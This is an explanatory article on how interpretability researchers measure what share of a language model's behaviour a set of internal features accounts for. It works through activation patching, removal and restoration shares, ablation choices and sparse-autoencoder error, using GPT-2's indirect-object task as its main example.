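# Mediation shares in language models: how much of a behaviour a set of features accounts for

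## What it means for features to account for part of a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. Researchers in this field often report their results as percentages. For example, they might find a group of internal features that seem to produce some behaviour of a language model, and write that "these 20 features account for 60% of the effect". Such a percentage is called a mediation share, after mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

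The most natural reading of the claim about the 20 features is that 60% of the behaviour would go away if someone set those features to the values they have when the behaviour is absent and changed nothing else. This experiment requires a comparison case without the behaviour and a way to change features inside a running model.

### Heads, features and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Inside the model, each token position has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer uses these vectors to compute updates, which it adds to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the layers only add to it, the vector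 after the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added.

Attention heads make some of these contributions. A head moves information between positions, for example from the vector at a name to the vector at the end of the sentence ten words later. The other contributions come from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small enough to analyse in detail, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

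Heads are easy to experiment on because there are few of them and the architecture keeps their outputs separate. They are harder to interpret because one head usually has several unrelated roles, as does a single entry of the vector (a neuron). The usual explanation, reviewed in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), is that a model can represent many more concepts than its vectors have entries, because each concept can have its own direction, which is a weighted combination of entries.

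Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each with its own strength. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has a strength of zero on most text and a high strength where the bridge comes up. Researchers change such a feature by adjusting its strength and putting the altered vector back into the model. Heads also count as features if "feature" means something inside the model that one can read and change. Shares are calculated the same way for both, and many of the published experiments use heads.

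### A patching experiment from start to finish

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word. This prompt, which shows the behaviour, is the clean prompt, and the model's run on it is the clean run. The counterfactual prompt should match the clean prompt in everything except what drives the behaviour. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" has the same grammar, but no name occurs twice, and neither Mary nor John appears. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is a convenient measure of the behaviour.

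Patching means replacing an internal value in one run with its value from another run and observing the output. To patch the set of 20 features, the researcher first runs the model on the Alice prompt and stores each feature's value. She then runs the model on the Mary prompt, overwriting each of the 20 features with its stored value when the model computes it. The later layers compute as usual from the altered vectors. Finally, she compares the resulting logit difference with that of the unpatched clean run.

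The experiment also works in the opposite direction, with clean values going into a run on the Alice prompt. Together with the two untouched runs that makes four measurements. The numbers here are invented:

| Prompt | Values of the 20 features | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean | clean | 3.5 |
| clean | counterfactual | 1.7 |
| counterfactual | clean | 2.3 |
| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.5 |

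The total effect is the change in the output measure between the counterfactual run and the clean run, 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. It is the denominator of the mediation share. It involves no patching and depends only on the two prompts and the choice of measure, so it can't be used alone to identify which parts of the model are responsible for the change.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes the two possible numerators in plain terms: how much of the behaviour is lost when only the set of features takes its alternative values, and how much comes back when only the set returns to its original values. Dividing each by the total effect gives two shares.

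- Removal share = (3.5 − 1.7) / 3.0 = 60%
- Restoration share = (2.3 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 60%

Interpretability papers also call the two operations noising and denoising. Both give the same result here because the 20 features add 1.8 to the logit difference and the rest of the model adds 1.2, each regardless of the other.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that removal and restoration give the same effect whenever this kind of additivity holds. A quick check is whether the two patched outputs have the same sum as the two unpatched ones (1.7 + 2.3 = 3.5 + 0.5). Real models often fail this check, and then the same set of features has one share under removal and a different share under restoration.

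In the simplest case, the claim that 20 features account for 60% of a behaviour is true if changing all 20 together moves the output by 60% of the total effect. Nobody measured the features one at a time, and their individual effects need not sum to the joint effect.

### Variance explained and probe accuracy

Two other numbers look similar to a mediation share but measure something else. One is the fraction of activation variance that a set of features explains. Researchers often report it for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations. The other is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's internal values.

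Explained variance, probe accuracy and mediation share can differ, as a toy case shows. Suppose the vector at some position differs between the clean and counterfactual runs along just two directions. The first direction changes by 10 units, but no later layer uses it. The second changes by 1 unit, and each unit raises the logit difference by 3. Variance scales with the square of the change, so the first direction explains 100/101 of the variance across the two runs, or about 99%. A probe on it can also distinguish the runs without error. Yet patching it doesn't change the output, so its mediation share is 0%. The second direction explains about 1% of the variance and has a mediation share of 100%.

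Mueller and colleagues warn that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating it, so probing returns many false positives. A set of features with a nonzero share must have different values in the two runs, because otherwise patching would change nothing. But the size of that difference, or how easily a classifier detects it, does not determine the size of the share.

### Where the ratio comes from

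Epidemiologists studied this ratio long before researchers began patching language models. In 1992, Robins and Greenland formalised the question of what fraction of a benefit bypasses a given mediator, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) sets out their answer. In their example, quitting smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, partly through its effect on hypertension. They imagined people who quit but whose hypertension status stays what it would have been if they had kept smoking. The change in these people's risk is the "pure direct effect". Dividing it by the total effect gives the fraction that bypasses hypertension, and the remainder is the indirect effect. In the table of four runs, the direct effect is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, or 40% of the total, and the remaining 60% is the removal share.

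Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, measured the indirect effect by restoration, which gives the mediator its "treated" value while everything else stays untreated. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. To find the effect that runs through aspirin, one withholds the drug and gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models, but need not in nonlinear ones.

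Terms for the effects measured from these two starting points are inconsistent. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the restoration effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in which "natural indirect effect" means the removal effect and "pure indirect effect" means the restoration effect. The run a paper starts from is therefore a safer guide to which effect was measured than the term used for it.

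In epidemiology, the ratio of indirect to total effect is called the "proportion mediated". The documentation paper for *manymome*, a statistics package, gives the formula for linear models as *ab* / (*ab* + *c′*), where *a* is the change the cause produces in the mediator, *b* is the change in the outcome per unit of the mediator, and *c′* is the contribution of the direct path. These quantities are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient. With a language model, one can run both prompts, which is a large part of why the method transfers so well.

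In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied causal mediation analysis to language models, using gender bias as their test case. After "The nurse said that", their GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. On a related task, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers, they patched the attention patterns of GPT-2 small and found that patching 10 heads together had the same effect as patching all 144.

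This claim resembles the one about 20 features, but the denominator is different. Ten heads matched the effect of *all the heads*, and some of the total effect bypassed the attention patterns. Vig and colleagues found that in this model the heads' joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, and that the two summed approximately to the total. The 10 heads therefore accounted for more than half of the total effect, but not all of it.

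*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later also changed the scale to the logarithm of an odds ratio, so that the total effect would split more reliably into direct and indirect parts.

Mediation is now a standard term in interpretability research. The survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, classifies research by the kind of mediator it uses, such as neurons, heads or learned directions. It also criticises most studies for using ad-hoc evaluations and calls for standardised ones. Percentages illustrate this problem. The survey's 2024 preprint defines an indirect effect as the difference in output with and without the intervention, so researchers who want to report a share have to choose a denominator. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study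 of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a "mediated fraction" of 0.030 for four attention heads in a model of astronomical data. The denominator is the effect of switching off one earlier head, so the figure does not mean that the four heads account for 3% of the model's behaviour.

### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

The prompt about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name, and it has become a standard test case for methods of this kind. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This criterion is lenient because it compares only two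 words, and the mean probability of the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the same task with sparse features, reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names, like the Alice prompt. Neither of the original names appears in these prompts, so the mean logit difference should be near zero and the total effect near 3.56.

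A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that carry out something like this procedure. Three of the groups (duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) detect that "John" has already occurred and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John".

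The three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counting from zero), do the last step. At the end of the prompt, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The remaining group is eight backup name movers. They do little to move the right name to the output in an undisturbed run, but they take over when the name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

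## Choosing the prompts, the output measure and the replacement values

To calculate what share of the indirect-object behaviour the 26 heads carry, a researcher has to choose which counterfactual prompts to use, what to measure at the output and which values to substitute for the heads' own. The share has no numerical value until she has made these choices, and reasonable people can make them differently.

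### The counterfactual prompt

The prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol contains three unrelated names. Another common counterfactual swaps Mary and John, so the right answer to "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" is "John".

In the swapped prompt, one name still occurs twice, in the same positions as before. A head that only detects the repetition and its position therefore produces nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing. With three unrelated names, no name repeats, so patching the same head removes the repetition signal.

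Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two designs by ranking all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one. All four induction heads ranked in the top 26 with unrelated names, with head 5.5 in second place, but none did with swapped names. Swapping the names also raised the correlation between the removal and restoration rankings to 0.919, from 0.509 with unrelated names. This makes the results look more robust, even though the measurement now misses part of the mechanism.

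The denominator, which is the total effect, also changes. It is near 3.56 with unrelated names. If the model handles swapped prompts as well as the originals, their logit difference is about −3.56 on the same scale ("Mary" minus "John"), so the total effect is about 7.1.

Swapped names suit a claim about how the model carries the identity of the correct name to the output. They also keep the two prompts very similar, so the patched run stays close to something the model would normally process. Unrelated names suit a claim about the whole procedure, including how the model detects the repeated name. Neither design measures what makes the model predict a name at all, because a name comes next in all of these prompts.

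To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter stands for it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) therefore uses two kinds of counterfactual, one that changes the correct letter and one that changes the correct content. A set of features could have a large share under one and a small share under the other, and both numbers would be correct.

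### The output measure

Take a set of features for which the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 2 after removal and 0 in the counterfactual run. The removal share depends on what the researcher calculates from these three values:

| Output measure | Clean run | After removal | Counterfactual run | Removal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Two-way probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50% | 21% |
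| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The two-way probability is the probability of the right name if only the two names were possible, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) for a logit difference *d*. The total effect on this scale is 98.2 − 50 = 48.2 percentage points. Removal lowers the probability by 98.2 − 88.1 = 10.1 points, or 21% of the total effect. The accuracy row assumes that every prompt has these values and that a tie counts as half right. Removal doesn't change any answers, because the logit difference remains above zero, at 2.

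The choice of scale can also make removal and restoration give different shares. If restoring the set in the counterfactual run gives a logit difference of 2, the restoration share in logits is 50%, the same as the removal share. In probability, the restoration share is (88.1 − 50) / 48.2 = 79%, while the removal share is 21%. In accuracy, the restoration share is 100% and the removal share is 0%. The contributions of the features and the rest of the model add up exactly in logits, so the difference comes entirely from converting logits to probability or accuracy.

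Near 0% and 100%, probability changes little as the logit changes. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can therefore raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The guide generally recommends continuous measures over pass-or-fail ones, except in experiments that confirm a finding, since whether the model gets the question right is in some sense what people care about.

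Another reason to prefer logits is that direct contributions to a logit difference are nearly additive, because the model computes logits from the sum in the residual stream by a linear map, apart from a rescaling step. However, a logit difference involves only two words. It rises equally whether the right name's logit goes up or the wrong name's goes down, and it doesn't show whether a third word has overtaken both.

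Measuring the output by probability can hide features that work against the right answer, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) discusses. If the right answer already has a probability near zero, a feature that lowers it further has almost no visible effect. The paper also patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject stood out more in probability than in logit difference, with a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22. With random noise instead of the matched counterfactual, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

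A feature can account for a much larger share of a logit margin than of a model's decisions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about chest X-rays, changed its answer when the question was reworded. Feature 3818 of a sparse autoencoder at layer 17 is strong for formal wordings ("Is there evidence of") and weak for casual ones ("Does this show"). They ran the model on the reworded question and undid the change in this feature. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the shift in the yes-minus-no logit difference, but it restored the original answer in only 23 cases (15%).

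Both numbers come from the same intervention on the same cases, but they differ because an answer changes back only if the margin crosses zero. If rewording moves the margin from +1 to −1, undoing 45% of the shift leaves it at −0.1, and the answer stays flipped. If rewording moves it from +2 to −1, undoing 45% of the shift brings it to +0.35, and the original answer returns.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also set feature 3818 to zero on every question, which reduced the flip rate on 4,407 questions from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative drop of 31%. The 45% figure measures a different effect, because it comes from a different intervention and different prompts. Changing any one of the five features that differed most between wordings reduced flips by 18 to 31%. With feature 3818 at 31% and the other four at 18% or more, the reductions add up to at least 103%, so they can't all be separate portions of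 the flips.

The feature accounts for 44.8% of the margin shift, on average, in cases that the researchers selected because the answer flipped. Saying that it accounts for about half of the flips would therefore be a poor summary.

### The replacement values

The first experiment on feature 3818 replaced the feature's value with its value from the original question, and the second replaced it with zero. Researchers commonly use five kinds of replacement value, and each removes something different.

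| Replacement | What goes in | What it removes | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | zero | everything the component carries, including what is the same on every prompt | the component may never output zero in normal use |
| Mean | the average over a set of prompts | what varies across those prompts | the average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Resampled | the value from a random other prompt | what varies across prompts | the new value carries information about the wrong prompt |
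| Matched counterfactual | the value from the paired prompt | what differs between the two prompts | the model may never have seen this mixture of two prompts |
| Optimal | the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | what varies across prompts | the researcher has to fit it anew for each set |

Whether a connection appears to matter can depend on whether we remove everything it carries or only what varies between inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer whose workings are known because it was compiled from a hand-written program. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are an "x". One connection inside it matters only because it carries the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input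 does no damage, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information.

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the indirect-object task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the explanation should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation is appropriate if it should take that mechanism for granted and cover only which name the model chooses.

Zero is a more unusual value for some features than for others. An attention head may never output exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues considered the zero point arbitrary. In the sparse autoencoder for MedGemma, by contrast, only about 77 of 16,384 latents are active on a typical token, so zero means the feature is absent. Setting many active latents to zero at once can still produce a vector unlike any the model normally computes.

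Replacing a feature's value with its mean can also produce a value that never occurs. If a feature is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, which it never takes on any prompt. A value resampled from another prompt does occur, but that prompt may be unrelated to the current one. Some researchers add random noise instead, which can take the model even further from its normal states. The measured effect also depends on how far the new value is from the old one.

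Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, either because it makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or because it conflicts with everything else the model has computed. Researchers studying a component's importance usually want to measure only deletion.

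Optimal ablation searches for the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement amounts to drawing a constant from some distribution, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

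The extra damage was large in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component (an attention head or MLP), optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Matched counterfactual values came much closer, with optimal ablation doing 89% as much damage as they did. These percentages are based on changes in the model's predictions overall, so they don't translate directly into shares of a logit difference.

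The advantage of using matched counterfactual values for a mediation share is that patching every internal value exactly reproduces the output of the counterfactual run, so the share of the whole model is 100% by construction. Replacing every value with zeros, means or optimal constants generally gives a different output, so the numerator and denominator of the share measure different kinds of change.

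Li and Janson object that a matched value still depends on the current prompt and so can leak information about it. This is a fair objection to measuring everything a component contributes, but it has less force for a share, because whatever the two prompts have in common is not part of the total effect. They also object that for many behaviours, especially general ones, nobody knows how to construct a well-matched counterfactual. This practical objection is harder to answer. A researcher without a well-matched counterfactual may have to use a mean or an optimal constant, and should then say what output she counts as 0% of the behaviour.

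### How far results move

A circuit is a set of components, often with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually replace the values of everything outside it and calculate how much of the full model's performance remains, a score they call faithfulness. Faithfulness is closer to a restoration share than to a removal share, since only the circuit keeps its clean values. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task scored 87%.

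Miller and colleagues repeated this test with small changes to the method. The score was lower with resampled values than with means, and lower when they replaced values at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. It was much higher when they replaced individual connections instead of whole components. Some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

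The share also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Take two prompt pairs with total effects of 4 and 0.5, and suppose removing a set of features causes a loss of 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the average loss by the average total effect gives 1.5 / 2.25 = 67%. Calculating a share for each pair first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues likewise got much higher scores by averaging percentages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

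A much larger test followed in August 2026. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would give the same description of how the model works. He used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices: the method for finding the circuit, the kind of ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the output measure, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt template and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One search method failed to run, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

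The same code turned each circuit into one of nine short descriptions. Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the next most common placed it in a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Of the single choices, fixing the output measure lowered the disagreement most, to 59.4%. Fixing the kind of ablation lowered it only to 70.1%, and fixing the counterfactual prompts to 70.9%, but the combination of these two choices explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size.

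Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the description, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible. For random circuits the figure was 38.2%, so the search methods did better than chance, but only by 11.1 percentage points.

Mahale did not measure mediation shares, but his results are relevant to them. Researchers have to choose a set of features before measuring its share, and their choice of prompts, output measure and replacement values affects which set they find. The 73.2% also depends on which combinations were kept. The discard rate ranged from 0.3% for one output measure to 77.9% for another, and a single measure produced 52% of the circuits that were kept. A replication on a second model is planned, but the evidence so far covers one model and one task.

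Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search method fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open research models. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

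Mahale found the opposite when he compared what his circuits did. The circuits agreed on which individual prompts they got right barely more often than chance. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, and Mahale also varied the method. Together they suggest that changing the vocabulary may leave the underlying computation intact, but we can't assume the same when the method changes.

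Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy could be up to 85 percentage points higher when a test kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections. But on the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the test on individual connections gave the higher score. Researchers therefore can't assume that keeping every outgoing connection will always raise the score.

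### What to write down before the experiment

Once the results are in, it is easy to prefer whichever settings gave the cleaner number. A written plan should contain at least the following:

- The clean prompts, the rule that turns each one into its counterfactual, and the number of pairs. The templates belong here too, because Miller and colleagues got consistently higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence.
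- The features in the set and the procedure for choosing them, preferably on prompts that play no part in the final measurement. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) follows this practice and fits the directions for patching on separate calibration pairs.
- The token positions at which the values change, and whether all later components receive the new values or only some of them.
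- The replacement values, including the prompts behind any average.
- Whether the share is for removal, restoration or both.
- The output measure and the exact answers it compares. A claim about decisions also needs a count of the decisions that changed.
- The averaging formula, and the rule for dropping pairs whose total effect is too small to divide by. In one test in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, such a rule kept 229 of 256 pairs.
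- A control intervention of similar size. Sadanandan and Behzadan set an unrelated feature of similar average strength to zero, and the flip rate barely moved (15.6% to 15.4%).
- The alternative settings for a second run, and what result would count against the claim. Mahale fixed his thresholds in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

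## Measuring the share of a whole feature set by joint intervention

Once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the output measure and the replacement values, she can measure the share with the same four runs per prompt pair as in the 20-feature example.

### The procedure

1. Split the prompt pairs into a selection group and a test group. Pairs about the same person or object belong in the same group, because otherwise some test pairs are near-copies of selection pairs.
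2. Choose the set of features using the selection group only, and don't change it afterwards. Features can rank highly on some prompts partly by chance, and measuring the set on those same prompts would count the luck as part of the share.
3. For each test pair, run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual prompt without changing anything. Record both outputs and store the value of every feature in the set at every relevant token position.
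4. Run the clean prompt again with the whole set at its stored counterfactual values. This is the removal run.
5. Run the counterfactual prompt again with the whole set at its stored clean values. This is the restoration run.
6. Combine the results from all test pairs into two shares.
7. Calculate an interval for each share, and repeat the measurement with random sets of the same size.

Let *Y*(*p*, *s*) be the output measure for prompt *p* when the set has the values *s*, with 1 for clean and 0 for counterfactual. *Y*(1, 0) is then the output of the removal run and *Y*(0, 1) that of the restoration run. The two shares are:

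- Removal share = [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)] / [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)]
- Restoration share = [*Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)] / [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)]

Both shares came to 60% in that example, but they often differ in real models, so it is worth doing both runs.

The numerator of the restoration share is Pearl's natural indirect effect, which Tyler VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) cites Pearl for its "indirect effect", but its formula starts from the clean run and inserts values from the other prompt. In the terms used here, that is a removal effect with the sign reversed. The formula still fits Pearl's definition, which starts from whichever condition counts as untreated, because the paper treats the clean prompt as that condition.

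### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues tested whole sets of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The task was subject-verb agreement, with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. To test a circuit *C*, they replaced everything outside it by its average over the data and calculated

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

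Here *m*(*C*) is the average output measure with only the circuit intact, *m*(*M*) is the value for the full model, and *m*(∅) is the value with every component set to its average. Completeness is the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit. A good circuit should have faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0, because the model should lose most of its performance without the circuit.

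These scores become mediation shares if the replacement values come from matched counterfactual prompts instead of averages. The completeness test is then the same as the removal run, and its score is 1 minus the circuit's removal share, so a circuit with a removal share of 60% would score 0.4.

Faithfulness equals 1 minus the removal share of everything outside the circuit. If the circuit and its surroundings together make up one layer, this is the same as the circuit's restoration share. If the circuit spans several layers, the two can differ, because in a restoration run the circuit's clean values can change later features outside the circuit, which then affect the output. The faithfulness test blocks these routes by holding everything outside the circuit at its replacement value.

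Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. Yet ablating only a few of the nodes eliminated the performance, so removing a behaviour can take far fewer features than recovering it.

They left the earliest layers out of these tests because components there tend to respond to specific words, which may not recur in the test sentences. They also acknowledge that the comparison with neurons is not entirely fair, because some of their nodes are the parts of the model's vectors that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, rather than features.

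### The reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder writes the model's vector at one position as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

where *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *v*ᵢ is its direction (called the decoder direction), *b* is a constant and *ε* is the reconstruction error. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the error made up 1–15% of the variance.

The cleanest way to patch a set *S* is to add only the change in its decoded features:

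*x*_new = *x* + Σ (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ, summed over the features in *S*

where *f*ᵢ′ is the stored value from the other run. The other features' contributions and the error stay as they were.

Some researchers instead replace the whole vector with the autoencoder's output, which drops the reconstruction error. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this in Gemma 2 2B while setting groups of features from several layers to zero. When they zeroed a group that represented China and asked for the country's capital, the model's most likely answer was "Madrid", at 39%, instead of "Beijing". Dropping the error does little harm when testing which answer the model switches to, but it is a problem when measuring a share, because the output can change even if no features are set to zero. The baseline would have to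 be a run that also drops the error but leaves the features unchanged.

Suppose that a total effect of 3.0 passes through one position in one layer, and that the contributions add up. The 20 features in the set contribute 1.8, all other features 0.6, and the change in the autoencoder's error 0.6. If the researcher keeps the error in every run, the set accounts for 1.8 / 3.0 = 60% of the effect, and all the features together account for 80%. If she drops the error from every run, the total effect falls to 2.4 and the set's share rises to 75%. The 75% is a share of what the autoencoder captures, not of the model's behaviour. Patching the error on its own and reporting its share, here 20%, helps readers avoid confusing the two.

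Error terms may have a large effect without containing a separate mechanism. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Later tests on Gemma 2 2B used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model has to continue with a plural verb. Replacing nearly all the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages reduced the faithfulness score to 0.13. Restoring a small group of features in layers 16 to 21 to their original values brought it back to about 1.

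One explanation is that the errors mainly supply inputs to those later features. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the errors could also affect the output by another route, with the restored features compensating for that effect. It does show that the share of an early error term and the share of later features can largely be the same effect, measured at two points.

### Overlapping directions

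An autoencoder's dictionary has more directions than the vector has entries, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, raising one feature by 10 units also raises the reading along the other direction by 3.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper bound on how far overlaps between features can distort the output when someone changes a single feature. One part of the bound grows with the square of the change times the sum of the squared cosines between that feature and all the others. Many small overlaps can therefore matter. A hundred features, each with a cosine of 0.05, together add as much to the sum as one feature with a cosine of 0.5.

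They also trained an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap and then adapted the model to it. The overlap fell, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems didn't change significantly. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer. But a share measured this way describes the adapted model and may not hold for the original.

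When a researcher patches a set of features jointly, overlap between their directions causes the most trouble if she removes the directions by subtracting projections. Take a state of (1, 0) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The state's projections onto them have lengths 1 and 0.8, and subtracting both leaves (−0.64, −0.48) rather than zero, because this removes the shared part twice. Solving for both coordinates together before subtracting leaves (0, 0). Adding decoded changes, as in the formula above, avoids this particular error.

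### Sets that extend over several layers

If the features in a set lie in different layers, patching an early one can change a later one. Say that a set consists of feature A in layer 5 and feature B in layer 10. A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. B is the sum of A and a contribution from outside the set, which is also 1 or 0. The output equals B, so the total effect is 2. A researcher could try to remove the set in several ways:

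- **Hold B fixed.** She overwrites both features with their counterfactual values. The output falls to 0, which gives a removal share of 100% for the set.
- **Let the model recompute B.** She overwrites only A. B falls to 1, because the outside contribution is still there, and the share is 50%. This is the share of A alone.
- **Subtract the original difference from B.** She overwrites A and then lowers B by 2, the difference between the two unpatched runs. But patching A has already lowered B by 1, so B ends up at −1 and the share is 150%.

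Subtracting the original difference is a bug that is easy to introduce with sparse-autoencoder features, because patching them means adding a change to the vector. The *f*ᵢ in the formula has to be the feature's current value in the patched run, not its value in the original run.

Features outside the set normally recompute. Holding some of them fixed as well measures only the part of the effect that reaches the output without going through them. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, repeated some of their patches with all later attention patterns frozen. The part of the effect that disappeared had passed through changes in attention. A share measured this way should be labelled as such, since it can be much smaller than the ordinary share.

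### A test with a known answer

Bugs of this kind are hard to spot when the result is plausible, such as 62%, so it helps to run the same code on a case where the correct share is known. Patching the entire residual-stream vector at every position of one layer must give a share of exactly 100%. The later layers get all their information about the prompt from these vectors, so they produce the output of the other run.

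Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for prompts of equal length with aligned positions and the same padding, in models where each layer reads only the output of the previous one. The result also holds for the vector at the last position after the last layer, because the next-token logits depend only on that vector. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher has to patch the error as well as every feature. If she leaves out the error, she measures the share of all the features together, which was 80% in the example above.

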